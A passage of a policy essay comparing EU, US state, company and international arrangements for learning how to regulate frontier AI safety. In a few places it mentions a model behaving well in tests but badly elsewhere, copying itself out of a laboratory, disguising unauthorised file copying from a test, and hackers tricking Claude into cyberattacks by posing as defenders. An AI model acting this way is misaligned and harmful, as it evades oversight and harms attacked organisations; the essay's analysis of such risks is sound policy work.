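Some of the required reports would be useful in an experiment. A developer must explain the assumptions behind its estimate of when it will reach a new tier, much as a manager in Holling's approach would write down an expected catch. If the developer predicts two years and reaches the tier in six months, the AI Office has reason to trust its other forecasts less. The developer must also describe the conditions under which its case for releasing a model would no longer hold.

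The code also requires "state-of-the-art" testing, so developers may have to do more over time even if the text stays the same. If a developer finds a more efficient method that is at least as safe, the code's preamble recommends considering it for wider adoption. But showing that the method is at least as safe requires comparable results.

### Why the AI Office can't easily compare developers

When the Commission endorsed the code, it acknowledged that the code has no formal performance indicators, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It considered the reporting duties adequate for now. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers' reports are hard to compare because developers use their own definitions.

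One of Martino Lena's examples concerns OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. When the model refused to attempt a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but it makes a large difference to the score. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 25 and refuses 35. It scores 75 per cent if refusals count as successes, 40 per cent if they count as failures, and about 62 per cent if the developer leaves them out. Two developers that count refusals differently could therefore report very different scores for equally dangerous models.

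Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers have to make such choices. Each developer would report what it chose at each point and why, but would remain free to choose. This would standardize the reports without standardizing the tests. It would also take little work compared with running a new set of tests on every model, although developers would have to disclose choices they now make privately.

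The AI Office has other ways to get information. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. If the AI Office asks every developer the same questions, it could start comparing developers before anyone revises the code.

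It would need enough specialists to do so. When the code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 people working on the AI Act overall. They also wanted a team to follow new technical developments, because nobody had that job and the existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

Developers also have their own forum, a taskforce that the AI Office set up in February 2026 to help the code's 29 signatories apply it consistently, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital rules. Meta had not signed the code, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The taskforce held its fourth meeting in July, on safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The taskforce could compare the developers' methods,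 but if its main aim is consistency, it could also settle on one before anyone has tested the others.

### How the code changes, and what signing it is worth

The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It can propose changes in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules. The chairs also wanted a way to make emergency changes that would take effect immediately, though only in rare cases.

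Signatories don't have to accept the changes. The AI Office invites them to sign the new version, and they can withdraw from the code at any time. A developer that stays out must still show that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission expects it to explain how its measures do this, for instance by comparing them with the code, and warns that the developer may get more requests for information and for access to its models. This is a mild penalty default, so a developer might prefer the extra paperwork to a much stricter code.

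Only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament's research service notes. Signing the code doesn't create one, although Martino Lena and others say it does and the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards. A signatory can still use the code to help show that it complies, and the Commission will focus on whether the signatory keeps its promises.

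The weaker legal effect may make the code easier to revise. Companies defend an old harmonised standard partly because following it protects them in court, and they would lose less if the AI Office replaced a test in the code. But the weaker effect also gives developers less reason to sign.

Revising the code also can't fix an outdated number in the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The chairs wrote the code's safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to use its power to update the threshold, and to consider criteria other than the amount of computation.

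### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. The AI Act requires every EU country to set up an AI sandbox or join one, and companies can choose whether to take part.

Suppose a start-up has built software that ranks job applicants. It agrees a plan with the national regulator and runs the software on past applications. The regulator finds that the software ranks older applicants too low, so the start-up corrects and retests it. At the end, the regulator writes a report that the start-up can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. As long as the start-up follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, but it remains liable for any harm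 it causes.

The Act also requires national authorities to report on their sandboxes every year and publish at least a summary. The reports should cover incidents, lessons and, where relevant, possible changes to the Act. Crum saw little organised comparison in the Act, but these reports could supply some.

The EU has very little experience with AI sandboxes so far. In August 2025, only Spain had a working one, and 16 of the 27 EU countries had not announced any plans, according to Deirdre Ahern's count, cited by Marcelin. Lawmakers have since moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. They also allowed the AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole EU, according to an official European Parliament summary.

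Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December that year, the Spanish regulator published guidelines on complying with the AI Act, based on what it had learned from the sandbox. The trial improved official advice within months, but this doesn't show that the 12 systems became safer or that the guidelines would suit companies that hadn't volunteered.

Evidence from finance has a similar gap. Marcelin reports studies suggesting that financial sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and increased investment in start-ups. Both effects benefit companies, but a sandbox could produce them without protecting customers any better.

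If all 27 countries hosted 12 systems each, the EU would have 324 cases, probably including several hiring tools that different regulators had supervised in different ways. But some countries will have more staff and money than others, and Marcelin warns that companies may pick the least demanding sandbox. If all of a regulator's participants pass, it might have attracted good companies or been less demanding. No one could tell which unless countries recorded the same facts about each system.

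Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, argue that some legal uncertainty is useful here, because regulators and developers have to work out together what a vague requirement means in practice, and they can't do that if a standard has already fixed its meaning. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues still want legal certainty in the long run, and warn only against settling the rules too soon. Their argument is mostly theoretical and gives little guidance on how long the uncertainty should last. While it lasts, small companies have to pay for legal advice, and job applicants may get less protection than lawmakers intended.

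### The state laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. California also requires smaller developers of such models to report these incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
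| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts lives at immediate risk. Illinois also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These summaries matter because a developer may use its most capable model for months before releasing it.

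All three laws leave developers free to choose their tests and safeguards, but lawmakers have copied much of the wording from one another. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two.

Illinois's main addition is the audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other states' laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the auditor and developer must have no financial interest in each other, and that the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Such standards are much less developed for AI safety than for accounting, which has had them for decades, so the first few audits may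 use quite different methods. That would let Illinois compare them.

The public may not see enough of the audits to tell whether one auditor found problems that another missed. Crowell & Moring report that the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary", within 30 days of receiving the audit. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* instead mentions redacted reports. State officials can request the full report, so they at least could compare auditors' findings.

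California's law has its own provisions for learning. From 2027, the state's emergency agency must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Each year, the Department of Technology must also recommend any changes needed to the law's definitions, which could help prevent a repeat of the outdated $100 million threshold in the bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The legislature still has to vote on the recommendations. In New York, a new office will publish yearly reports on the developers.

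The states have borrowed from one another too quickly to learn from results. When Illinois's governor signed SB 315, California's law had been in force for six months and New York's had not yet taken effect. Illinois lawmakers could read the other laws and hear complaints about them, but had hardly any evidence of how well those laws worked.

### Company safety frameworks

Developers published safety frameworks before any of these laws required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares companies' frameworks with the EU code. It lists versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September 2025, so companies revise them.

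Companies may not be learning from one another's choices. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but nobody required the two companies to compare their evidence. The EU code now requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks omit it. A common list of risks can therefore correct an omission even when nobody has agreed on how to test for the risk.

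Competition can also lead companies to weaken their promises. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax some safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because its rivals were pressing ahead. Both companies were responding to others, as participants in a peer review are supposed to, but they were responding to their rivals' speed and promises, without evidence that weaker safeguards worked as well.

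Companies sometimes change a requirement in their safety frameworks just before it would take effect. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its next security level had to protect against, about a week before it released its first model under that level. It may have realised that the original promise was impractical. The EU code now requires a changelog, which lets outsiders see such a change and read the company's reasons, but they can't easily tell whether the change made the model's weights less secure.

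Frameworks are also becoming more alike. The evaluator METR (2025) published a sample framework that companies can copy freely, based mainly on the EU code but also on METR's comparison of existing company policies. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety practices fit the code. A common layout makes it easier to find the same promise in two frameworks, but companies that copy one template may also copy its omissions.

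### Joint testing by national institutes

In November 2024 several governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes to align their test methods and share their findings, according to a Commission notice archived by Longterm Wiki. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise. Each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, on several languages and on whether it made up facts missing from a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

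This finding was more useful than a ranking of models would have been. Suppose one institute reports that a model fails 10 per cent of a safety test and another reports 20 per cent. If they had tested different models, everyone would probably assume that the second model was more dangerous. When both test the same model, they can compare their instructions, settings and scoring to find what caused the gap.

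A second exercise covered ten languages. On average, the models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check the software that graded the answers. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for data leaks, fraud and cyberattack skills. The institutes used what they learned in one exercise to plan the next.

The exercises have limits. The institutes could test Llama without a company's permission because its weights are public, but they usually need permission to test the most capable models. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Most of the joint tests also covered fairly ordinary faults, because governments are reluctant to share tests for dangers such as biological weapons. The institutes also can't make a developer act on what they find.

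### Who compares the results?

| Arrangement | Shared goal open to revision? | Choice of means? | Results reported and compared? | Does the comparison change the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with a review at least every two years | Wide, except on management | Reported to the AI Office, but no published comparison | Not yet |
| EU sandboxes | Partly, since reports can suggest changes to the AI Act | Yes, within an agreed plan | Yearly reports required, but little experience so far | Spain's trial led to guidelines |
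| State laws | Partly, since California reviews its definitions yearly | Wide | Reported to each state, but no joint comparison | Not yet; states have copied wording |
| Company frameworks | No, each company sets its own goal | Almost complete | Published in part and compared by outsiders | Sometimes, but often under competitive pressure |
| Joint testing | Yes, the institutes choose new aims for each exercise | Some, within a common plan | Yes, on the same models | It changes the tests, but binds no developer |

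Nearly all of these arrangements give companies a lot of freedom and require some reporting, but don't compare results. Joint testing is the clear exception, because several institutes test the same model, compare their results and improve their methods. Spain's sandbox is a partial exception, since the regulator learned from 12 systems but had no other country's trial to compare them with.

The AI Office may do more than the table shows. It receives unredacted reports from most leading developers and could be comparing them in private. Doing so might improve its enforcement, but developers and other governments wouldn't learn much from it, and the public couldn't check the AI Office's conclusions.

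The code offers a way to connect joint testing to a rule. Developers have to consider risk information from the AI Office and from initiatives it endorses, and the code gives the network of institutes as an example. If the institutes found that a popular test missed a certain kind of cyberattack, the AI Office could send that finding to every signatory without waiting for the next review of the code, and each would have to consider it when identifying its own model's risks.

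### One federal law or fifty state trials?

American politicians disagree about whether a federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these state laws. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal framework that would override them. The White House has so far relied on voluntary promises from the largest developers. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a four-point plan on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

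Supporters of state laws often cite Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. They argue that Illinois can find out whether audits work while California does without them, and other states can copy whichever does better. In their view, a single federal law passed now would end the trial before anyone had seen the results. Opponents of state laws reply that nobody is running a trial, since each state collects its own reports and no one has the job of comparing them. They add that companies have to pay lawyers to follow up to fifty sets of rules.

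Advocates of exploration and advocates of standardization both exaggerate how much the state laws differ for the largest developers. The three states have nearly the same law, so together they test about one policy, with audits as the main variation. This similarity also keeps the extra cost of complying with all three laws modest. A developer that reports every incident to all three states within 72 hours also meets California's longer deadline. The duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford the legal work.

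A harder problem for the laboratory argument is that the states regulate the same companies. If an Illinois audit makes OpenAI fix a model, people in California get the fixed model too, so researchers could learn almost nothing about the effect of audits by comparing harm in the two states. Brandeis's condition that a state's experiment not put the rest of the country at risk doesn't hold either, because a dangerous model that one state tolerates can hurt people in all the others.

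The argument for state experiments works better for local uses of AI. If one state requires employers to test hiring software for bias and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to applicants in each. But these may also be the uses for which companies most want a single rule. State rules on hiring and chatbots vary more and apply to smaller companies, so the opponents' complaint about cost is stronger here.

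States don't always welcome experiments by local governments. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the Illinois law stops cities from making their own AI rules. The reason is much the same as the reason companies want Congress to stop states from making theirs.

Congress could fund a federal body to collect the states' incident reports in one format and publish the findings, which would allow comparison without overriding state laws. It could also set a national minimum and let states go further. If it overrode the state laws and left only voluntary promises, companies would save some money, but the public would lose the common duties and the chance to learn from Illinois's audits.

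Those audits could still provide useful evidence, though not by comparing states. From 2028, Illinois officials could check whether auditors find serious problems that developers had left out of their earlier reports to California and New York. If auditors often do, the other states would have a good reason to require audits. If several years of competent audits find almost nothing new, Illinois could drop the requirement or audit less often. Officials would need to decide beforehand what counts as a serious problem, since a developer and its critics are unlikely to agree on a definition once they have seen the results.

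## Can a society learn by trial when mistakes may be irreversible?

Illinois will need several years of audits to learn whether the audits work, and its plan assumes that nothing disastrous happens in the meantime. Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and have time to learn from the results before they must decide again. River managers can usually count on both. If an artificial flood carries away too much sand, scientists can measure the loss within days, and the managers can run the dam differently next year. Critics of experimental regulation argue that with advanced AI, people may not survive the errors or have time to learn from them.

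### Harms that stay local and harms that spread

Suppose ten countries each test new AI products before companies may release them, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. If the product is hiring software that rejects older applicants, a missed fault hurts people in one country. That country can withdraw the software and compensate them, and the other nine can learn from its mistake. But if the product is a model that helps amateurs make a dangerous virus, one country's mistake can start an irreversible outbreak that spreads everywhere.

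The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this "weakest-link" problem in 1983, using an island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall. The height of the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods, however high the other landowners build.

| | Ten different tests | One shared test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A miss harms one country** | Half a country harmed on average, and rarely more than two | Half a country harmed on average, but always all ten or none |
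| **A miss harms everyone** | 40% chance that all ten suffer | 5% chance that all ten suffer |

If ten countries use different, independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of missing a fault, the chance that at least one test misses it is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), compared with 5 per cent for a single shared test. When harm stays local, different tests lead to no more harm on average than a shared test, and they leave most countries unharmed and able to compare results. When harm spreads, one miss is enough to cause a disaster, so using different tests makes a disaster eight times as likely. The gap would be smaller if the tests tended to miss the same faults, or if the committee that wrote the shared test had chosen a poor one.

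If a single country's warning stops the release everywhere, having ten tests instead reduces the risk. A dangerous model then gets out only if all ten tests miss the fault, which is far less likely than one test missing it. But there are more false alarms. If each test wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models, ten vetoes would block 40 per cent of them.

So letting countries differ in what they permit is much more dangerous than letting them use different tests. Countries could all require one shared test and add their own. A dangerous model would still have to pass the shared test, so the chance of a disaster could not rise above 5 per cent, and the extra tests might lower it.

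A shared minimum has to cover everyone who could cause the harm. Paz warns that regulation can move harm elsewhere. If nine countries obeyed a treaty and a tenth did not, the most careless developer might move to the tenth. Paz adds that some paths are impossible to reverse once companies and institutions have settled into them.

### How nuclear operators learn from near misses

Defenders of experiment can reply that dangerous industries learn a lot without a disaster each time. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in time. But the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months later, they made much the same mistake with their reactor at nearly full power,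 and about half its core melted.

American electricity companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its peer inspections work roughly like this:

1. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts borrowed from other plants spends a couple of weeks at a plant.
2. The team watches people work, interviews them and compares what it finds with INPO's written criteria for a well-run plant.
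3. It discusses the weaknesses with the plant's managers, who have to plan corrections. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
4. INPO shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives in private. A bad rating can also raise what the company pays to the industry's own insurer.

INPO also collects reports of failures and near misses from every plant. It picks out the important ones, recommends changes to all operators, and has its inspectors check whether each plant has made them. A system like this could have warned the operators at Three Mile Island about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

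The industry's record improved greatly. A typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. But INPO wasn't the only reason, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. Every operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare its members with other American plants.

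*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, explains that rival companies had reason to police one another because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The book also shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the government shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty, and another harsh report from INPO helped push out the company's leaders.

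Inspectors can also miss things. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the government had caught it. The record suggests that peer inspection backed by a regulator can make a dangerous industry safer, though nobody can say by how much.

### Could AI incident reports do the same?

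AI developers have started to publish accounts of incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The hackers had split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping with defensive security. Anthropic closed their accounts and warned the victims, and it published its report about two months after it noticed the attack.

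Other developers could read the report and try the same trick on their own models. In the nuclear industry, INPO would have turned the lesson into recommendations for every operator, and its inspectors would have checked at the next visit whether they had been followed. AI developers have no such inspectors. Governments will receive more reports because of the deadlines in the new AI laws, but mainly about serious incidents, so a company could still keep many near misses to itself.

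Competition also makes sharing harder. Most American nuclear companies in the 1980s sold electricity in their own territories and lost little by helping one another. INPO keeps most of its findings from the public, but the lessons reach other operators. The evaluator METR had unusually close access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

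METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence. That helps readers judge the conclusions but gives other safety teams little to copy. A trusted body could remove the commercially valuable details and pass on the safety lesson, though some lessons may be hard to separate from the details.

Inspectors of AI developers also need the backing of someone with power. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to comparing outside monitors at Anthropic with bank supervisors, because bank supervisors can call on serious government penalties. The history of Peach Bottom supports this objection. Inspectors had described the problem for years, but the company changed its leaders only after the government had closed the plant.

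A society can learn from near misses only if they come before a disaster. Reactors have several layers of protection, so engineers can study a failure that got past two of them and stopped at the third. A new AI danger might appear first in its worst form, or a model might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the potential severity of AI harms and the short time to respond make learning by doing undesirable or infeasible. AI safety bodies may not have the decades that nuclear safety bodies had to learn how to work together, because they may have to be ready before the first major accident.

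Mengesha therefore proposes a register of rehearsed responses. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority could then find gaps, such as two companies each expecting the other to shut down a server. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to follow their plan. Rehearsals let people make some mistakes without harm, but only in emergencies that somebody has thought of.

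### How many doublings fit into one round of learning?

Even if society could survive every mistake, AI might change before anyone had learned from them. METR measures this change with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The older estimate, given in the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, was seven months.

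At either rate, dividing the length of a learning process by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that fit into it:

| Process | Length | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River basin plan under the Water Framework Directive | 6 years | 10.3 | 20 | About 1 million times |
| EN 18286, from request to citation | 3 years 5 months | 5.9 | 11.4 | About 2,700 times |
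| Yearly peer review, as in the early employment strategy | 1 year | 1.7 | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| Quarterly review, as Xavier proposes | 3 months | 0.4 | 0.8 | About 1.8 times |

The top row shows how badly the schedules match, but it isn't a forecast. METR found time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A millionfold increase would mean tasks of about 13,000 working years, and the trend would presumably change long before then. *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning. The forum post put growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

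A yearly peer review is more realistic but still troubling. Suppose regulators compare their tests on a model that can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, or about three and a half working days. By the next meeting, the best models might handle tasks that take nearly seven weeks. A test that detected the older model copying files without permission might not detect a newer one that spread the copying over a month of ordinary work.

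Time horizons don't measure danger, though, and they may exaggerate overall progress. METR's estimate comes from tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest tasks to train models on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

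The failure to design useful evaluations is a problem for regulators, who could keep up more easily if AI sped up safety testing as much as software development. If writing a good test remains slow human work, models will keep improving faster than the tests.

Regulators can still learn some things fast enough to keep pace. They can run two tests on the same model within weeks, and a quarterly review spans less than one doubling. A finding about how to run a test, such as how to count refusals, may also stay useful through several generations of models. Regulators should probably expect what they learn about a particular model to go out of date quickly, and try to learn about methods instead.

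### The evidence dilemma

This speed makes the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report 2026 harder. A government that acts early may entrench a bad measure, but one that waits may leave people exposed, and the evidence it waited for may describe models that nobody uses any more.

The OECD could not rule out either a slowdown or a rapid acceleration in AI progress before 2030. Those who want to act can cite the possible acceleration, while those who want to wait can argue that, if progress slows, strict limits might block useful models to prevent a danger that never arrives.

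Xavier would avoid part of the dilemma by having governments classify each use of AI partly by whether people can reverse its errors. Under this proposal, governments would require safeguards now where harm is already well documented, as with fraud. Where harm is still uncertain, they would rely on monitoring and controls that tighten automatically.

This approach works well for software used in hiring, because officials can start with an imperfect rule and correct it. It works for irreversible harm only if the warning signs come early enough. If the first clear sign that a model can help make a biological weapon is an attack, an automatic response will come too late.

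### Proposals to slow the pace

People who want firm limits first argue that governments should change the speed of AI development because they can't make standards committees work much faster. Many of these people work for AI developers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, has 1,171 signatures from AI developers' employees, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported a slightly lower count on the day the letter appeared.

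The letter warns that automated AI research could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but does not ask for the slowdown itself. The letter's approach resembles Winter and Bullock's programme in building capacity first.

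Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter and soon went further. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that safety advocates had mostly asked for measures that preserve future options, such as transparency laws, and that such measures were not enough. In September, he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for developers to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

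In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law to do this, while still rejecting a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the proposal, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would have five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, without waiting for its release.
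- Government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both training and release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Models above certain levels of ability could not go ahead unless safety and security had improved to match.

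Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At METR's rate, 90 days is about 0.8 of a doubling and 14 days is about 0.13.

The wait would not stop research, because staff could keep using the previous model. Suppose that model lets them work at twice their unaided speed, which is close to what METR found at Anthropic, and a new one would raise this to 2.5 times. In a 90-day wait, they would do 180 days' worth of unaided work with the old model. The same work would take 72 days with the new model, so the wait would delay them by only 18 days. If the new model let them work at ten times their unaided speed, the work would take 18 days, and the wait would delay them by 72.

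In this example, a fixed wait slows progress only a little when each model is slightly better than the last, but a lot when each is dramatically better. That makes it useful against runaway progress. But the proposal would hardly slow ordinary progress, so committees that take three years to write a standard would still be far behind.

A longer wait would give evaluators time to test a model several times before it influenced its successor. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Nobody has published how many it would have found without the delay, or how serious the issues were.

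*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This close competition is also the best argument for a law requiring all of them to wait, because being careful would then not put a company behind any competitor the law could reach.

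### Would such powers protect the leading companies?

In late 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, read this as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are making. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that they may instead want rules that cement their position and keep out new competitors. White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

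Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because a company doesn't need to capture regulations it originated. Karpf accepts some of Amodei's worries but notes that they did not lead Anthropic to delay going public.

The objection applies to some parts of the plan more than others. A waiting period mostly disadvantages the company that has just built the best model, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. Small companies far behind the frontier would be exempt, but a company that had nearly caught up would suddenly have to pay for audits and evaluators, which a larger rival could afford more easily.

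The power to block training could protect incumbents the most. Suppose the law sets a limit just above the ability of the three best existing models and requires developers to prove that their safeguards work before exceeding it. The three companies that make those models could keep selling them while they collected the proof. A fourth company might have a better safety method but no comparable model to test it on, and investors might not fund one that the government could block.

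Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by applying the limits to existing models too, paying for newcomers' safety tests, and keeping company employees off the body that sets the thresholds. They would still need the companies' technical knowledge. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to check who writes the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Cigarettes cause cancer, for example, even if a ban on new brands might benefit existing tobacco companies.

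### Do limits compete with exploration?

If a limit on training stops anyone from building a model above a certain level, safety researchers can't study one, and they may not learn which safeguards would have worked. A limit based on a poor measure could also misdirect developers, as Kaplan fears with perplexity.

Limits can also make experiments possible. A firm limit marks the outer edge of Walters's doughnut, where the indefensible risks begin. Regulators can let developers try several safeguards below it, because a failed trial there is less likely to harm people in every other country. Without a firm limit, a cautious government might ban the trials.

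Agreeing on a limit may matter even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments in which people could pay into a shared fund to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know how much money was needed to prevent the disaster, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. A clear limit gives each company something definite to expect from the others, though inspectors would still have to check that they complied.

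Limits conflict most directly with exploration when mistakes would stay local and people could correct them. For example, a mandatory 90-day wait for every new hiring tool would mainly delay useful comparisons. A common limit on models whose failure could harm everyone also prevents some learning, but it makes people more likely to survive and use what they do learn.

The limits also need testing. Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as experimental, and outside evaluators could test it by recording when they find each serious problem in a new model. If they found most of the problems in the second month, 14 days would be too short. If they found nearly all of them in the first week, a 90-day wait would be hard to justify on those grounds.

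## How the choice should shift as evidence accumulates

If evaluators find that a 14-day wait is too short, a government can lengthen it. Evidence can also change what kind of arrangement makes sense. For instance, a government might replace an open comparison of safety tests with a law that requires one of them. Borrás and Radaelli, who found that the open method of coordination had a mixed record, drew up a table for making this kind of choice.

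### What decides between learning and law

The table sorts problems by three features. Uncertainty is high when nobody has a ready solution or can predict how people will react to one. Externalities are large when one country's policy strongly affects others, which is the main reason for countries to act together. The third feature is whether each party is tempted to break an agreement that it wants the others to keep. For example, governments could all protect their tax revenue by agreeing on a minimum rate, but each could then attract companies by going below it.

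| Effects on others | Temptation to defect | Nobody knows what works | A solution is known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Strong | Learn together, with incentives and sanctions | Binding law |
| Large | Weak | Learn together | Binding law plus voluntary convergence |
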